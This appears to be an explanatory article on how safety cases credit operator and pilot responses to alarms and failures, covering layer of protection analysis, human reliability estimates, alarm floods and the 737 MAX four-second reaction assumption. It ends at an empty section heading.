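# Crediting assumed operator and user responses as hazard mitigation

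## What it means to credit a person's response to a hazard

In safety engineering, crediting a person's response means counting on someone to notice a problem and correct it in time, and accepting a lower calculated risk or simpler equipment on that basis. For example, suppose a pipeline fills a fuel storage tank. If nobody stops the flow, fuel spills over the top and its vapor may ignite. An alarm sounds in the control room when the level gets too high, and the site's engineers argue that the tank is safe enough because the operator will hear the alarm and close the valve.

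Overflows are among the most common ways a process plant loses its contents, according to Chemical Processing's *Delve Deeper Into Level Overflow Incidents* (2021). After an overflow at the Buncefield depot north of London led to a huge explosion in December 2005, British industry and regulators rewrote their guidance through a joint body, the Process Safety Leadership Group. The group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives a worked example for a tank 20 metres high. At the fastest filling rate, the level rises 4 centimetres a minute, so an alarm set 28 centimetres below the top leaves seven minutes before fuel runs over. The group allots the first five minutes to the operator and the last two to an automatic cut-off.

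Most of the vocabulary of the subject comes out of this case. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm: a tank that goes on filling past its limit. A mitigation is anything that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as the alarm and its operator, the cut-off, or the wall around the tank that holds spilled fuel. (Process engineers, the Leadership Group included, often keep the word for measures that start to work only after fuel has escaped. The wider sense covers the alarm too.)

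A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, has nearly the same wording, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* adds that the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Credit is the reduction in risk or engineering requirements that a safety argument claims for a mitigation.

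An assumption is a statement that the engineers take as true without offering evidence for it. Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language that many engineers use for safety cases, gives assumptions their own symbol, an oval marked with an A. The research institute fortiss, in its published vocabulary for the notation, defines the contents of that oval as "intentionally unsubstantiated". "The operator will close the valve in time" begins as an assumption, even if someone later draws it with a different symbol.

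### The response sequence

Closing the valve in time is really several jobs. The person has to complete a response sequence:

1. Notice. Somebody has to be in the room, and the alarm must not disappear among others.
2. Recognise. The operator works out which tank is overfilling, and whether the alarm is real or the sensor has gone wrong.
3. Decide. The choice may be to shut a valve, stop a pump, or telephone whoever is sending the fuel.
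4. Act. This can take one click on a screen, or a radio call to a colleague who then walks across the site to turn a handwheel.

The Process Safety Leadership Group calls the same steps observe, diagnose, plan and action. Noticing is quick if an operator is present and the signal is clear. Diagnosis and planning are much harder to predict because they depend on training, the clarity of the instructions and whether the operator has met the situation before. On a well-run site the alarm is rare, so the operator may well be unfamiliar with it unless drills make up for the lack of experience. The group also advises caution about crediting a response when the operator may have to ask a supervisor what to do.

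All four steps have to finish within the time available, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. That moment comes before the fuel reaches the top of the tank, because the tank keeps filling while the valve closes. The time required to complete the steps varies between people and occasions, so an average is a poor guide. If half the operators on a site need more than five minutes, a five-minute allowance fails half the time. The Leadership Group tells analysts to consider the worst case, which is a new recruit or an experienced operator who has never seen this particular alarm.

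The other condition is that the fault must not disable the response. Suppose a tank overfills because its level gauge has stuck. An alarm driven by the same gauge stays silent, so the operator doesn't know to respond. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one fault that both creates the hazard and disables or hinders the response to it. The Leadership Group therefore allows no credit for an alarm from the failed gauge, or for closing a valve if the hazard began because that valve failed to close.

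It applies the same logic to people. If an operator's own mistake started the overflow, the simplest approach is to give no credit for the same operator correcting it. People often correct their own slips, but an operator who believes the fuel is going into tank 4 has a ready reason to disbelieve an alarm from tank 7. An analyst who still wants to credit the recovery has to show what would alert the operator to the error, and how long it would take.

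The equipment has to work as well. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve or pump at the far end as parts of one function. The claim fails if any one of them fails, which makes the whole weaker than its weakest part. Take the four human steps alone, and suppose that each goes right 19 times in 20, independently of the others. The chance that all four go right is

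0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

so the operator fails nearly one time in five. To bring that down to one in ten, each step has to succeed about 97.4% of the time, and this is before anybody allows for a dead sensor. Nor are the steps independent in practice. A minute lost over diagnosis is a minute less for reaching the valve.

Evidence about one step therefore does not carry over to the others. A log of promptly acknowledged alarms shows that operators notice the alarms, but not whether they understand them or do anything useful next.

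When a machine does most of the work, a person's response to a hazard can get worse even if the alarm and the valve work. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less well because it is usually right, and it mainly harms noticing. Automation bias is following automated advice, or failing to act when there is none, instead of checking for oneself. It mainly harms recognising and deciding.

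### Four forms of credit

What engineers get in return for the assumed response depends on the industry.

In a process plant, analysts credit an operator's response by assigning it a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protection fails when needed. The typical figure in HSE's *Control systems* is 0.1, which divides the calculated frequency of an overflow by ten.

Carmakers use a controllability class to represent the share of drivers or other people at risk who could avoid harm after a malfunction through "timely reactions" (FAME, *Controllability*, 2025). This source is an entry in an EU-funded glossary that draws on the car safety standard ISO 26262. The easier engineers judge the situation to control, the less rigour the standard requires of the electronics.

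In aviation, crediting a person's response can mean assigning a hazard a less severe class. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time and rated unintended activation of a flight-control function on the 737 MAX as "major", one class below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

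The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor, interpret, override and stop them. The Act doesn't assign this human oversight a numerical value or a class, but it counts it as a way to reduce risk, so a supplier can cite the person overseeing the system as the safeguard against wrong outputs.

These forms differ in how visible they make the assumption. Anyone who reads "0.1" in a calculation can ask where it came from. A rating of "major" at the top of a hazard sheet doesn't show that it depends on a pilot reacting quickly, so a reader has to find that assumption before challenging it. A general duty of oversight is even vaguer, because it can leave open what the person will notice and how soon.

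### An assumption in the place of evidence

The tank can overflow, but the argument is that an alarm will sound first and the operator will close the valve in time, so overflows will be rare enough to accept.

An engineer can produce a wiring diagram and a record of the last test for an alarm. The evidence for the operator's response is often only a written procedure, which records what the operator should do, but crediting the response requires evidence of what the operator will do. The Process Safety Leadership Group does not count procedures as protection in their own right, because a procedure alone "cannot identify a hazard or perform an action".

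Safety cases can include assumptions, since no safety case proves everything, and clearly labelling an assumption helps others see that it needs checking. Engineers go wrong when they base a conclusion on an untested assumption about behaviour as if it were a test result. The conclusion then seems as well supported as the evidence for the alarm, although it is only as reliable as the guess about the operator.

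Once a response is credited, the hazard tends to drop out of the analysis. The engineers mark the overflow as controlled, and the people who make later decisions seldom see the reasoning behind the mark. Nobody specifies an automatic cut-off or pays for a drill, because the analysis already assumes that the operator will handle the problem. The NTSB describes this mechanism for aircraft, where the requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training depend on the hazard's severity class. An optimistic assumption about the crew can therefore remove the work that might have shown it to be optimistic.

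When an engineer has assumed, without testing, that an operator will respond to a hazard, the operator may be blamed if an accident follows. Chemical Processing observes that investigators of an overflow often begin by asking whether the operator got an alarm, and that attention then goes straight to human error.

### Assumed and demonstrated responses

Engineers can legitimately credit an operator's response in a safety case if they have evidence of how often it works. If an operator fails to close a valve one time in ten, the response still prevents nine overflows in ten, and engineers can claim that much but no more.

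The Leadership Group's worked examples show the difference between stating a response time and supporting it with evidence. The example for the 20-metre tank gives a response time of five minutes between the alarm and the end of the flow. That figure may be right, but a reader has no way to check it. In another example, the company ran emergency exercises, timed them, and then adopted a conservative ten minutes for all its tanks. It wrote down the basis for the figure, undertook to review it after any relevant change, and put the documents on its audit schedule, so it has records to show a reader.

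Allowing for the longer response time reduces the storage a site can use, which partly explains why short times are attractive. On that company's tank, ten minutes of filling raises the level by 40 centimetres, or roughly 180 cubic metres of fuel. The company leaves that much room between the alarm and the overfill level, and the same amount again below the alarm for each earlier warning.

Demonstrating a response starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, stating who will act, which signal will alert them, what they will do and by when. Somebody then tests the claim with the sort of people who will be on shift, under the conditions they will face, including difficult ones. For alarms with a safety role, HSE says that "the claimed operator workload and performance should be stated and verified". It also wants sites to keep monitoring how often alarms sound, how quickly operators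 respond and how heavy their workload is. A test covers only the conditions in the control room on that day, so its result is out of date if the company later halves the night shift or adds two hundred alarms to the same screen.

The requirement can exclude real help. Field operators on many sites glance at tank levels as they pass, and occasionally one notices a rising level. The Process Safety Leadership Group accepts that these informal checks may reduce the risk somewhat, but allows no credit for them because no rule requires them and they can change over time without anyone's approval.

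Plants seem to meet this standard unevenly. Nixon and Johnson, human-factors inspectors at HSE, wrote in the summary of a 2026 talk that sites differ in how they show that their operators can spot, understand and respond to an alarm in everyday working conditions. Their inspections often find operators who misunderstand an alarm, which is a failure to recognise, or are unsure what to do about it, which is a failure to decide. A yearly test that the alarm sounds would not reveal either failure.

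## Operator response to an alarm as a protection layer

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a calculation that process engineers use to estimate how often an accident will happen. They begin with an initiating event, such as a gauge that sticks while a tank is filling, and estimate how many times a year it occurs. Then they list the protection layers, meaning the safeguards that can each stop the accident without help from the others and that don't share the others' faults. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the engineers multiply:

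accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × ...

An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of these layers. Here are some illustrative figures for the fuel tank. Something starts an overflow once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond in time on one occasion in ten. An automatic trip, which closes the inlet valve without anyone's help, fails on one occasion in a hundred. The result is

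0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year

or one in 10,000 years. The table below changes the operator's figure and leaves the rest alone.

| Operator's response | Initiating event (per year) | Operator PFD | Trip PFD | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Fails half the time | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Alarm uses the sensor whose failure started the event | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

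Suppose the company tolerates 0.0001 overflows a year. A trip that fails one time in a hundred meets that target only if the operator's response is credited. Otherwise, the company needs a trip that fails one time in a thousand, or another layer. No one can observe a tank long enough to confirm a rate of one overflow in 10,000 years, so the engineers have to justify both the inputs and their decision to multiply them.

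### Independence

Multiplying is valid only if the failure of one layer doesn't make the next more likely to fail. In the last row of the table, the alarm never sounds, so the PFD is 1 however good the operator is. If the trip reads the same gauge, its PFD is also 1, and the tank overflows once in ten years, as often as it would with no protection.

Sharing can be less obvious than that. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) counts everything between the process and the valve as part of the independent protection layer (IPL), including the isolation valves and the small pipes that connect an instrument to the vessel. The three engineers who wrote it work for a consultancy that sells this kind of analysis. The paper reproduces an analysis of storage spheres in which the operators, who rely on the level reading,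 might fail to switch away from a sphere that is running empty. The analysis gave the existing level alarm no credit because the level reading was part of the cause. A second alarm on separate transmitters could count, since operators would have more than an hour to switch, but the site first had to write instructions for the response and have every operator practise it once a year.

The same reasoning explains the rule against crediting operators with correcting their own mistakes. Whatever caused the mistake, perhaps fatigue or a faulty instruction, is often still there when the alarm sounds.

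The everyday control system, which holds levels and temperatures steady and on many plants also displays the alarms, is a harder case. A blog post from ISA, the International Society of Automation, describes a team that claims a factor of ten for the control function and another ten for an alarm on separate sensors, for a total of a hundred from one system. The post accepts that designers could argue the system is robust enough, but suggests that a hundred may be the most anyone should claim, partly because the layer includes a person. Bridges and colleagues start from a stricter rule, which gives no credit to an alarm that sounds through the control system if the analysis already counts that system as a layer, though they allow an exception.

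### How much a company may claim

LOPA users usually state credit as a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the PFD. A PFD of 0.1 gives a factor of 10.

HSE's main threshold is a factor of 10. If a site claims 10 or less for an alarm and its operator, HSE classes them as a low-integrity function, though the alarm still needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one. If the site claims more than 10, HSE treats the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip, and the site has to meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries. The standard allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system, so a site can claim more than 10, but only if the system meets the engineering requirements for a trip.

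The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), whose alarm guide many regulators use, sets the same threshold. For a claimed risk reduction factor above 10, its *Safety Related Alarm* requires a design that meets safety integrity level 1 or higher on the standard's scale of reliability, and an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 for the complete function, including the operator.

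According to the consultancy Kenexis, clause 9.3 of IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction claimed for the everyday control system as a protection layer to a factor of 10, and allows no more than two such claims per scenario. The clause requires the layers to be independent, and a later clause calls for assessing common causes of failure. Kenexis adds that a standby controller does not count as redundancy.

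The equipment alone makes large claims difficult. In an example calculation, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* puts the contribution of the sensor, electronics, screen and valve to the PFD at 0.045 for ordinary control hardware and 0.024 for safety-rated hardware. With the ordinary hardware, a total PFD of 0.1 leaves the operator this much room:

1 − 0.9 / 0.955 ≈ 0.058

So the operator has to succeed about 94 times in 100 for the whole layer to succeed 90 times. Neither set of hardware can support a risk reduction factor of 100, even if the operator never fails. Better equipment would lower the layer's minimum failure probability, but a site that claims a factor of 100 needs to show that it has such equipment.

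*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), which draws on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, found that some companies allow no credit for alarms in LOPA and others allow up to a factor of 100. For the same tank, with the other figures unchanged, those two policies give risk estimates a hundred times apart. The difference comes from company rules, so it isn't evidence that the operators at one site are better than those at the other.

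Most of the practical guidance falls between the two policies. Bridges and colleagues limit the operator's PFD in LOPA to 0.1. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that Dow Chemical built to judge whether a single credit of 0.1 is justified. The tool does not cover a second credit. The website Human Factors 101 is stricter. Its author, a former HSE inspector, writes in *Alarm management* that his first principle as a regulator was that the safety of a major hazard must not depend on a human response to an alarm. A facility could meet this principle and still take some credit for the operator's response if its automatic layers were enough on their own.

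### Where human error probabilities come from

Bridges and colleagues rank four ways an analyst can arrive at a failure probability of 0.1 for the operator's response, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic industry figures, a prediction based on the details of the task, and records from the site itself. They reject the view, held by some companies, that a procedure and a training programme are enough to justify that figure.

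The third way, prediction, uses human reliability analysis, which developed largely around nuclear power. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear industry. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a display or turning a switch, and looks up an error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and for the chance that somebody catches the error, and combines them. THERP also accounts for dependence, meaning that a person who fails at one action is more likely to fail at the next.

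Diagnosis is treated separately because it depends heavily on time. Bridges and colleagues cite figures from the handbook for a nuclear control room, where the chance of a correct diagnosis is 90% if the staff have at least 10 minutes and 99% if they have 40. On those figures, an operator with 40 minutes to diagnose a fault has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. That alone equals the total failure probability in a claim of 0.01, which also has to cover a missed alarm or a stuck valve.

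The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. The analyst picks a general type of task, which comes with a base error probability, and then identifies the conditions that make error more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies and calculates

error probability = base × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] × ...

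with one bracket for each condition.

Suppose an operator has to find and close the right valve. The following numbers are made up to show the arithmetic and do not come from HEART's tables. The base probability is 0.01. Shortage of time can multiply it by up to 10, and inexperience by up to 3. The analyst decides that the shortage of time is 40% as bad as it could be, and the inexperience 50%:

- Time: (10 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 4.6
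- Inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- Error probability: 0.01 × 4.6 × 2 = 0.092

The operator's estimated error probability is just under 0.1, which earns the credit, though adding the hardware's failure probability could change that. A second analyst agrees about everything except the shortage of time, which she puts at 60%. Her bracket comes to 6.4 and her error probability to 0.128, so the operator earns no credit. Both analysts' arithmetic is correct, and it is hard to see what either could measure to prove the other wrong. HSE warns that HEART needs expert application and is subject to user error, and HSE's guidance on alarm functions leaves open what reliability to assign to an operator.

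### Predictions against real reactor crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2014, tested methods of this kind against the performance of fourteen licensed crews. The crews responded to simulated accidents in a full-scope reactor simulator at Halden, Norway, without knowing beforehand which accidents they would face. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods including THERP and HEART, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions. The assessors reviewed these predictions before seeing any crew results.

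One of the accidents was a broken tube in a steam generator, the heat exchanger in which the reactor's hot coolant boils water for the turbine. The crew has to identify the leaking generator and isolate it. All 14 crews succeeded in the basic version. In the harder version, the radiation readings that normally help them had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task as the study required.

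In the other accident, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start an emergency method of cooling, called bleed and feed, before the generators boiled dry. Simulator problems reduced the sample to ten crews. All ten succeeded in the plain version, but seven missed the deadline when two of the three level readings were wrong. The NRC judged that the crews had enough time if they detected that the level had fallen far enough to require bleed and feed. The displays showed trends that would have revealed the problem, but the crews were busy with the procedure for restoring the water supply and did not stop to think about them. They failed at the recognition step of the response sequence, and it isn't obvious that a longer deadline would have helped.

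Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the analysts' remaining predictions differed by a factor of about 100 on average for the broken tube, and by 10 or slightly more for the lost water supply. Many predictions were too low for the hardest actions. Some analysts had left out diagnosis, and others had correctly listed the difficulties but had not adjusted their estimates for them. No method was consistently cautious. A method that gave one of the highest estimates for one action could give one of the lowest for another, so a regulator can't treat any single method's estimates as a safe upper limit.

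The analysts' predictions were partly right. Most analysts expected trouble with the hardest action in the second accident, giving it a failure probability above 0.1. As a group, they ranked the four hardest actions in the first accident in roughly the right order. One of their errors was being too pessimistic. All seven crews that missed the deadline for bleed and feed still started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most analysis teams had applied the THERP rule for dependence, which assumes that one failure makes another more likely, and had predicted worse. The rule emphasizes static factors, such as whether the same crew is acting. It gives little weight to new information, which may give a crew a better reason to act as the plant's condition changes.

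It remains unclear how much of the spread came from the methods and how much from the analysts. The study could not test whether different analysts would reach the same answer with the same method, because that requires several teams per method. A later review, *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, puts the spread at close to a factor of 1,000 and attributes much of it to the analysts, who had little clear guidance and had to rely on their own knowledge and experience. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) documents this study and a second benchmark with crews, the US HRA Empirical Study, and includes comparisons within a single method.

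The usual LOPA credit is a factor of 10, and estimates by competent teams with the same detailed description of an action can differ by that much or more. A predicted PFD of 0.08 is therefore weak grounds for claiming 0.1. The methods seem more useful for finding out why an operator might fail, and the NRC gave more weight to those findings than to the numbers. The NRC's results also come from reactor crews with detailed emergency procedures. An operator alone on a night shift at a fuel depot may do worse, or better because the task is simpler.

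### Alarm floods

The reactor crews had misleading instruments. Operators can also fail because a plant upset produces too many alarms at once, which engineers call an alarm flood. One disturbance sets off others, each with its own alarm, and the important alarm may arrive among dozens of others.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is a standard example. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and lightning started a fire that shut one of them down. The staff kept another unit, the catalytic cracker, running. An outlet valve on one of its vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open, and pumps kept pushing flammable liquid in. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line,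 which was not built to take it. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also found screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and it criticised the attempts to keep the unit running. Because of these other problems, the accident is poor evidence that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion. It does show how a common cause can affect both the plant and the operators' response. The storm upset the plant, and the alarms that followed, along with the false valve reading, made it harder for the operators to understand what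 was happening.

A PFD that engineers estimate for a quiet shift can miss this entirely. Suppose an operator fails one time in 20 when the tank alarm sounds alone, and half the time in a flood. If one overflow in ten begins during a flood, the average is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

and the credit just survives. If four in ten begin during a flood, the average rises to 0.23. Floods may fill only a few hours of the year, but LOPA needs the failure rate on the occasions when somebody has to act, and plant upsets produce more than their share of those.

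The usual remedy is to have fewer alarms. HSE wants every alarm to be useful to the operator and to have a defined response, and Human Factors 101 adds that a signal with no definable response shouldn't be an alarm. Some sites also use software that changes which alarms are active as the state of the plant changes. Logerot's *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* recommends this to reduce alarm floods, but notes that an alarm cannot protect anyone if somebody has disabled, shelved (temporarily silenced) or suppressed it. A site that is reducing its alarms therefore has to keep track of the ones that appear in its LOPA, or it may silence one of them.

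### The case for keeping the credit

For these reasons, some companies give operators no credit. One argument against this policy is that automatic systems fail too. Bridges and colleagues also point out that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, which a simple trip cannot do.

The simulator results support this more than the failures suggest. With clear indications, all 14 crews found and isolated the broken steam generator, and all ten analysed crews started the emergency cooling in time. The crews were trained and had procedures and accurate instruments. The results still don't quite prove a PFD of 0.1, because the NRC calculated that for an action with no failures in 14 attempts, the true failure probability could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13.

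The case for crediting an operator's response is stronger when the process is slow. An operator with an hour to switch between storage spheres can check a second gauge, ask a colleague to look, and try again if the first valve sticks. Bridges and colleagues accept a PFD of 0.1 without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, follows explicit instructions, can act alone, and gets some feedback that the action is working. The figure is still expert judgement, which they rank as the weakest kind of support. They give no LOPA credit if the operator would have to diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before.

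Practice also matters, particularly for alarms that almost never sound. The same engineers use a formula in which the estimated failure probability falls as an operator meets or rehearses the alarm more often. Going from once a year to once a month cuts the estimate by a factor of more than four. The formula is the consultancy's own, so the exact factor warrants some caution. The engineers also have more direct evidence from actual plants. In 98 drills at three companies, operators carried out the right response within the time limit every time. Average times were between 2 and 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30. However, each drill began when someone handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice it.

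## Assumed and measured response times

The average response times in those plant drills were well within the limits, but the slow responses are the ones that fail. The time required and the time available both vary from one occasion to the next, so an engineer can state only the probability that a response will be completed in time.

In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah propose a measure that a regulator could use, the share of responses that finish too late, and treat anything below 0.1% as acceptable. Demonstrating a rate that low by trial alone would take about 3,000 responses without a single late one. They therefore suggest a computer simulation, whose accuracy depends on the range of times assigned to each step of a procedure. Each range reflects how visible the step's cue is and how often the operator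 performs the step.

### A worked example

Response times usually bunch together at the fast end and trail off slowly at the other. Nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, but a person who misreads the first sign of trouble may need a minute or more. Analysts often describe this shape with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. It takes two numbers: the median, which half the responses beat, and the log standard deviation, σ, which sets how widely they spread. The share of people who finish in time is

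Φ( ln(time available ÷ median) ÷ σ )

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

In an illustrative case, pilots have 10 seconds to respond to a failure, their median response time is 5 seconds and σ is 0.6. Then ln(10 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.6 is about 1.16, and Φ(1.16) is 0.88, so 88% of pilots respond in time. If the median is 8 seconds, only about 65% do, even though the typical pilot still has two seconds to spare.

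In the first case the mean response time is 6 seconds, four seconds below the 10-second limit, but one pilot in eight still responds too late. To achieve a failure rate of one in ten, the usual credit for an operator in a process plant, these pilots would need 10.8 seconds. They would need 20 seconds for one in a hundred, and about 32 seconds, more than six times the median, for Sherry and Bashatah's one in a thousand.

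So far the deadline has been a fixed 10 seconds. If it also varies, with a median of 10 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4, the success rate drops from 88% to 83%. This still assumes that the deadline and the pilot's response time are independent, which is optimistic because a storm can both shorten the deadline and distract the pilot.

The formula also assumes that everyone eventually works out what is wrong. If one pilot in ten never does, no amount of time will raise the success rate above 90%.

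### Where aviation's four seconds came from

When a manufacturer tests how an aircraft behaves after an autopilot failure, the test pilot deliberately waits before recovering, so that the aircraft strays about as far as it might with an ordinary crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the length of the wait in its guidance. A 2023 report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors*, describes the wait as at least one second to recognise the failure, then one to three seconds to react, depending on the phase of flight. Sherry and Bashatah list a three-second reaction delay for climb, cruise, descent and holding. The delay is one second on approach, when the FAA assumes that pilots watch the aircraft closely, and zero just before touchdown.

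According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), manufacturers seem to have added together the one second and three seconds in these test-flight instructions and designed aircraft on the assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. The review team came from several countries' aviation authorities and examined the aircraft's certification after two fatal accidents.

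The four-second figure matters because engineers use it to calculate how far a fault will progress before the pilot responds. On the 737 MAX, an automatic function could move the stabilizer, the adjustable tail surface that balances the aircraft in pitch, at 0.27 degrees a second. In four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which the designers expected a pilot to overcome without trouble. In ten seconds it would move 2.7 degrees. The force needed to turn the manual stabilizer wheel also increases with airspeed and with how far the stabilizer is out of position, so a pilot who responds late has a harder task and less time to do it.

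The review team looked for studies that supported the FAA's recognition and reaction times and found none. It traced the three-second figure to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Autopilots have since become much more reliable, and the team doubted that pilots still watch them so closely. It also objected to using test pilots as the model, because they know which failure is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect a failure.

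The FAA's rules on evidence made the problem worse. They required a manufacturer to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was less than one second, so a manufacturer that assumed exactly one second did not have to justify that assumption, no matter how hard the failure was to recognize.

The lack of supporting studies had been noted long before 2019. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, quote a 1983 law journal article that made the same point about the three-second and one-second delays for small aircraft. They also report that the FAA office responsible for those aircraft suggested the figures came from airline pilots' responses in a 1960s study at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. If so, the figures had some basis, but the Joint Authorities team couldn't find it, and pilots' responses from the 1960s would be doubtful support for a modern cockpit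 anyway.

Using a fixed delay in flight tests makes results comparable between aircraft. It also avoids exposing test pilots to a dangerous failure for a minute just because some pilots might take that long to respond. GAMA accepts that manufacturers may keep using standard times if they validate them for the failure in question with representative pilots and allow for surprise. These conditions are a notable concession from the industry that would have to pay for the tests, although a 2020 US law had already called for realistic response times in the design of large transport aircraft.

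### Private and commercial pilots with a failing autopilot

Beringer and Harris, who worked for the FAA, measured how long pilots took to respond to failures. In their first study, 29 pilots flew a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engined light aircraft. All were qualified to fly on instruments and had at least 300 hours' experience. The researchers told them that the study concerned the routine use of autopilots, then introduced a failure every 13 to 15 minutes. In a second study, 24 pilots, some of them from the first group, faced four more failures.

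The failures ranged from obvious ones, such as a motor that rolled the aircraft at up to 15 degrees a second, to subtle ones, such as an attitude indicator (the instrument that shows whether the wings are level) that slowly drifted while the autopilot followed it. The worst involved the pitch trim, a small tab on the tail that holds the nose up or down so that the pilot doesn't have to. If its motor runs uncontrolled, the pilot can interrupt it by holding down a switch, but has to pull a circuit breaker to stop it permanently.

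| Failure | Timed action | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | Slowest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll motor runs to its stop | Disconnecting the autopilot | 3.1 | 7.3 | 42.8 |
| Autopilot rolls past its target | Disconnecting the autopilot | 8.5 | 16.5 | 107.1 |
| Nose slowly drifts down | Disconnecting the autopilot | 15.4 | 24.8 | 73.7 |
| Attitude indicator drifts | First diagnosis | 34.8 | 48.8 | 263.0 |
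| Pitch trim runs nose-up | First action | 6.9 | 10.5 | 39.2 |
| Pitch trim runs nose-up | Pulling the circuit breaker | 23.5 | 35.4 | 109.7 |
| Pitch trim runs nose-down | Pulling the circuit breaker | 16.1 | 36.4 | 160.0 |

The only response time under four seconds is the median for the roll motor. In every row, a few very slow responses pull the mean well above the median. If the times were lognormal, the gaps between mean and median would imply values of σ between about 0.8 and 1.3. The worked example used 0.6, so it underestimated the share of slow responses. With a median of 5 seconds and 10 seconds available, raising σ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the success rate from 88% to 78%.

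Even these means can leave out the slowest people. In the first study, three of the 29 pilots never diagnosed a failure that made the nose drift. They kept flying by hand against an autopilot that was still engaged. Because they had no finishing time, the researchers left them out of the average, which is statistically reasonable, but these failures are the most important cases to count in a safety argument.

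Response time also depends on what pilots choose to do after they notice a failure. In the first study's roll failure, 18 pilots disconnected the autopilot straight away, taking 6 seconds on average. Another ten first overpowered it by hand for a while, and averaged 26 seconds. These ten had noticed the problem but chose to keep flying with the autopilot engaged, sometimes for ordinary reasons. Some organizations prefer their pilots to work with a malfunctioning autopilot when the fault seems mild, and an owner who watches the fault develop can describe it to the repair shop. Experience did not prevent this. Over half the pilots who overpowered the autopilot flew as part of their job, and they had received more recent instruction than the others.

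The two runaway trim failures show why a response time has to be compared with the time available. The median time to a first action was 6.9 seconds when the trim ran nose-up and slightly faster, 6.1 seconds, when it ran nose-down. Yet the researchers had to freeze the simulator to rescue only one pilot across all four failures in the first study, while in the second study the nose-down trim alone ended the flight for 13 of the 24 pilots, who either exceeded the aircraft's speed limit or were still descending fast within 100 feet of the ground. On one typical run, the nose was 18 degrees below the horizon less than seven seconds after the failure.

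A warning tone made no apparent difference, although the groups were too small to be conclusive. Seven of the 13 lost flights had the tone and six did not. In the first study, two pilots did not hear the tone, perhaps because they had lost some high-frequency hearing.

These results come from a simulator that didn't move, so the pilots couldn't feel the aircraft roll. The simulated autopilot also stayed connected during a trim runaway, whereas the real model disconnects itself. Beringer and Harris thought the FAA's delays were adequate for failures that come with strong accelerations and need only a simple response, but asked for longer delays where the failure is subtle. With the fast roll motor, most pilots moved the controls against the roll before or while they disconnected the autopilot, and this countering usually kept the bank within limits.

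### Airline pilots and test pilots

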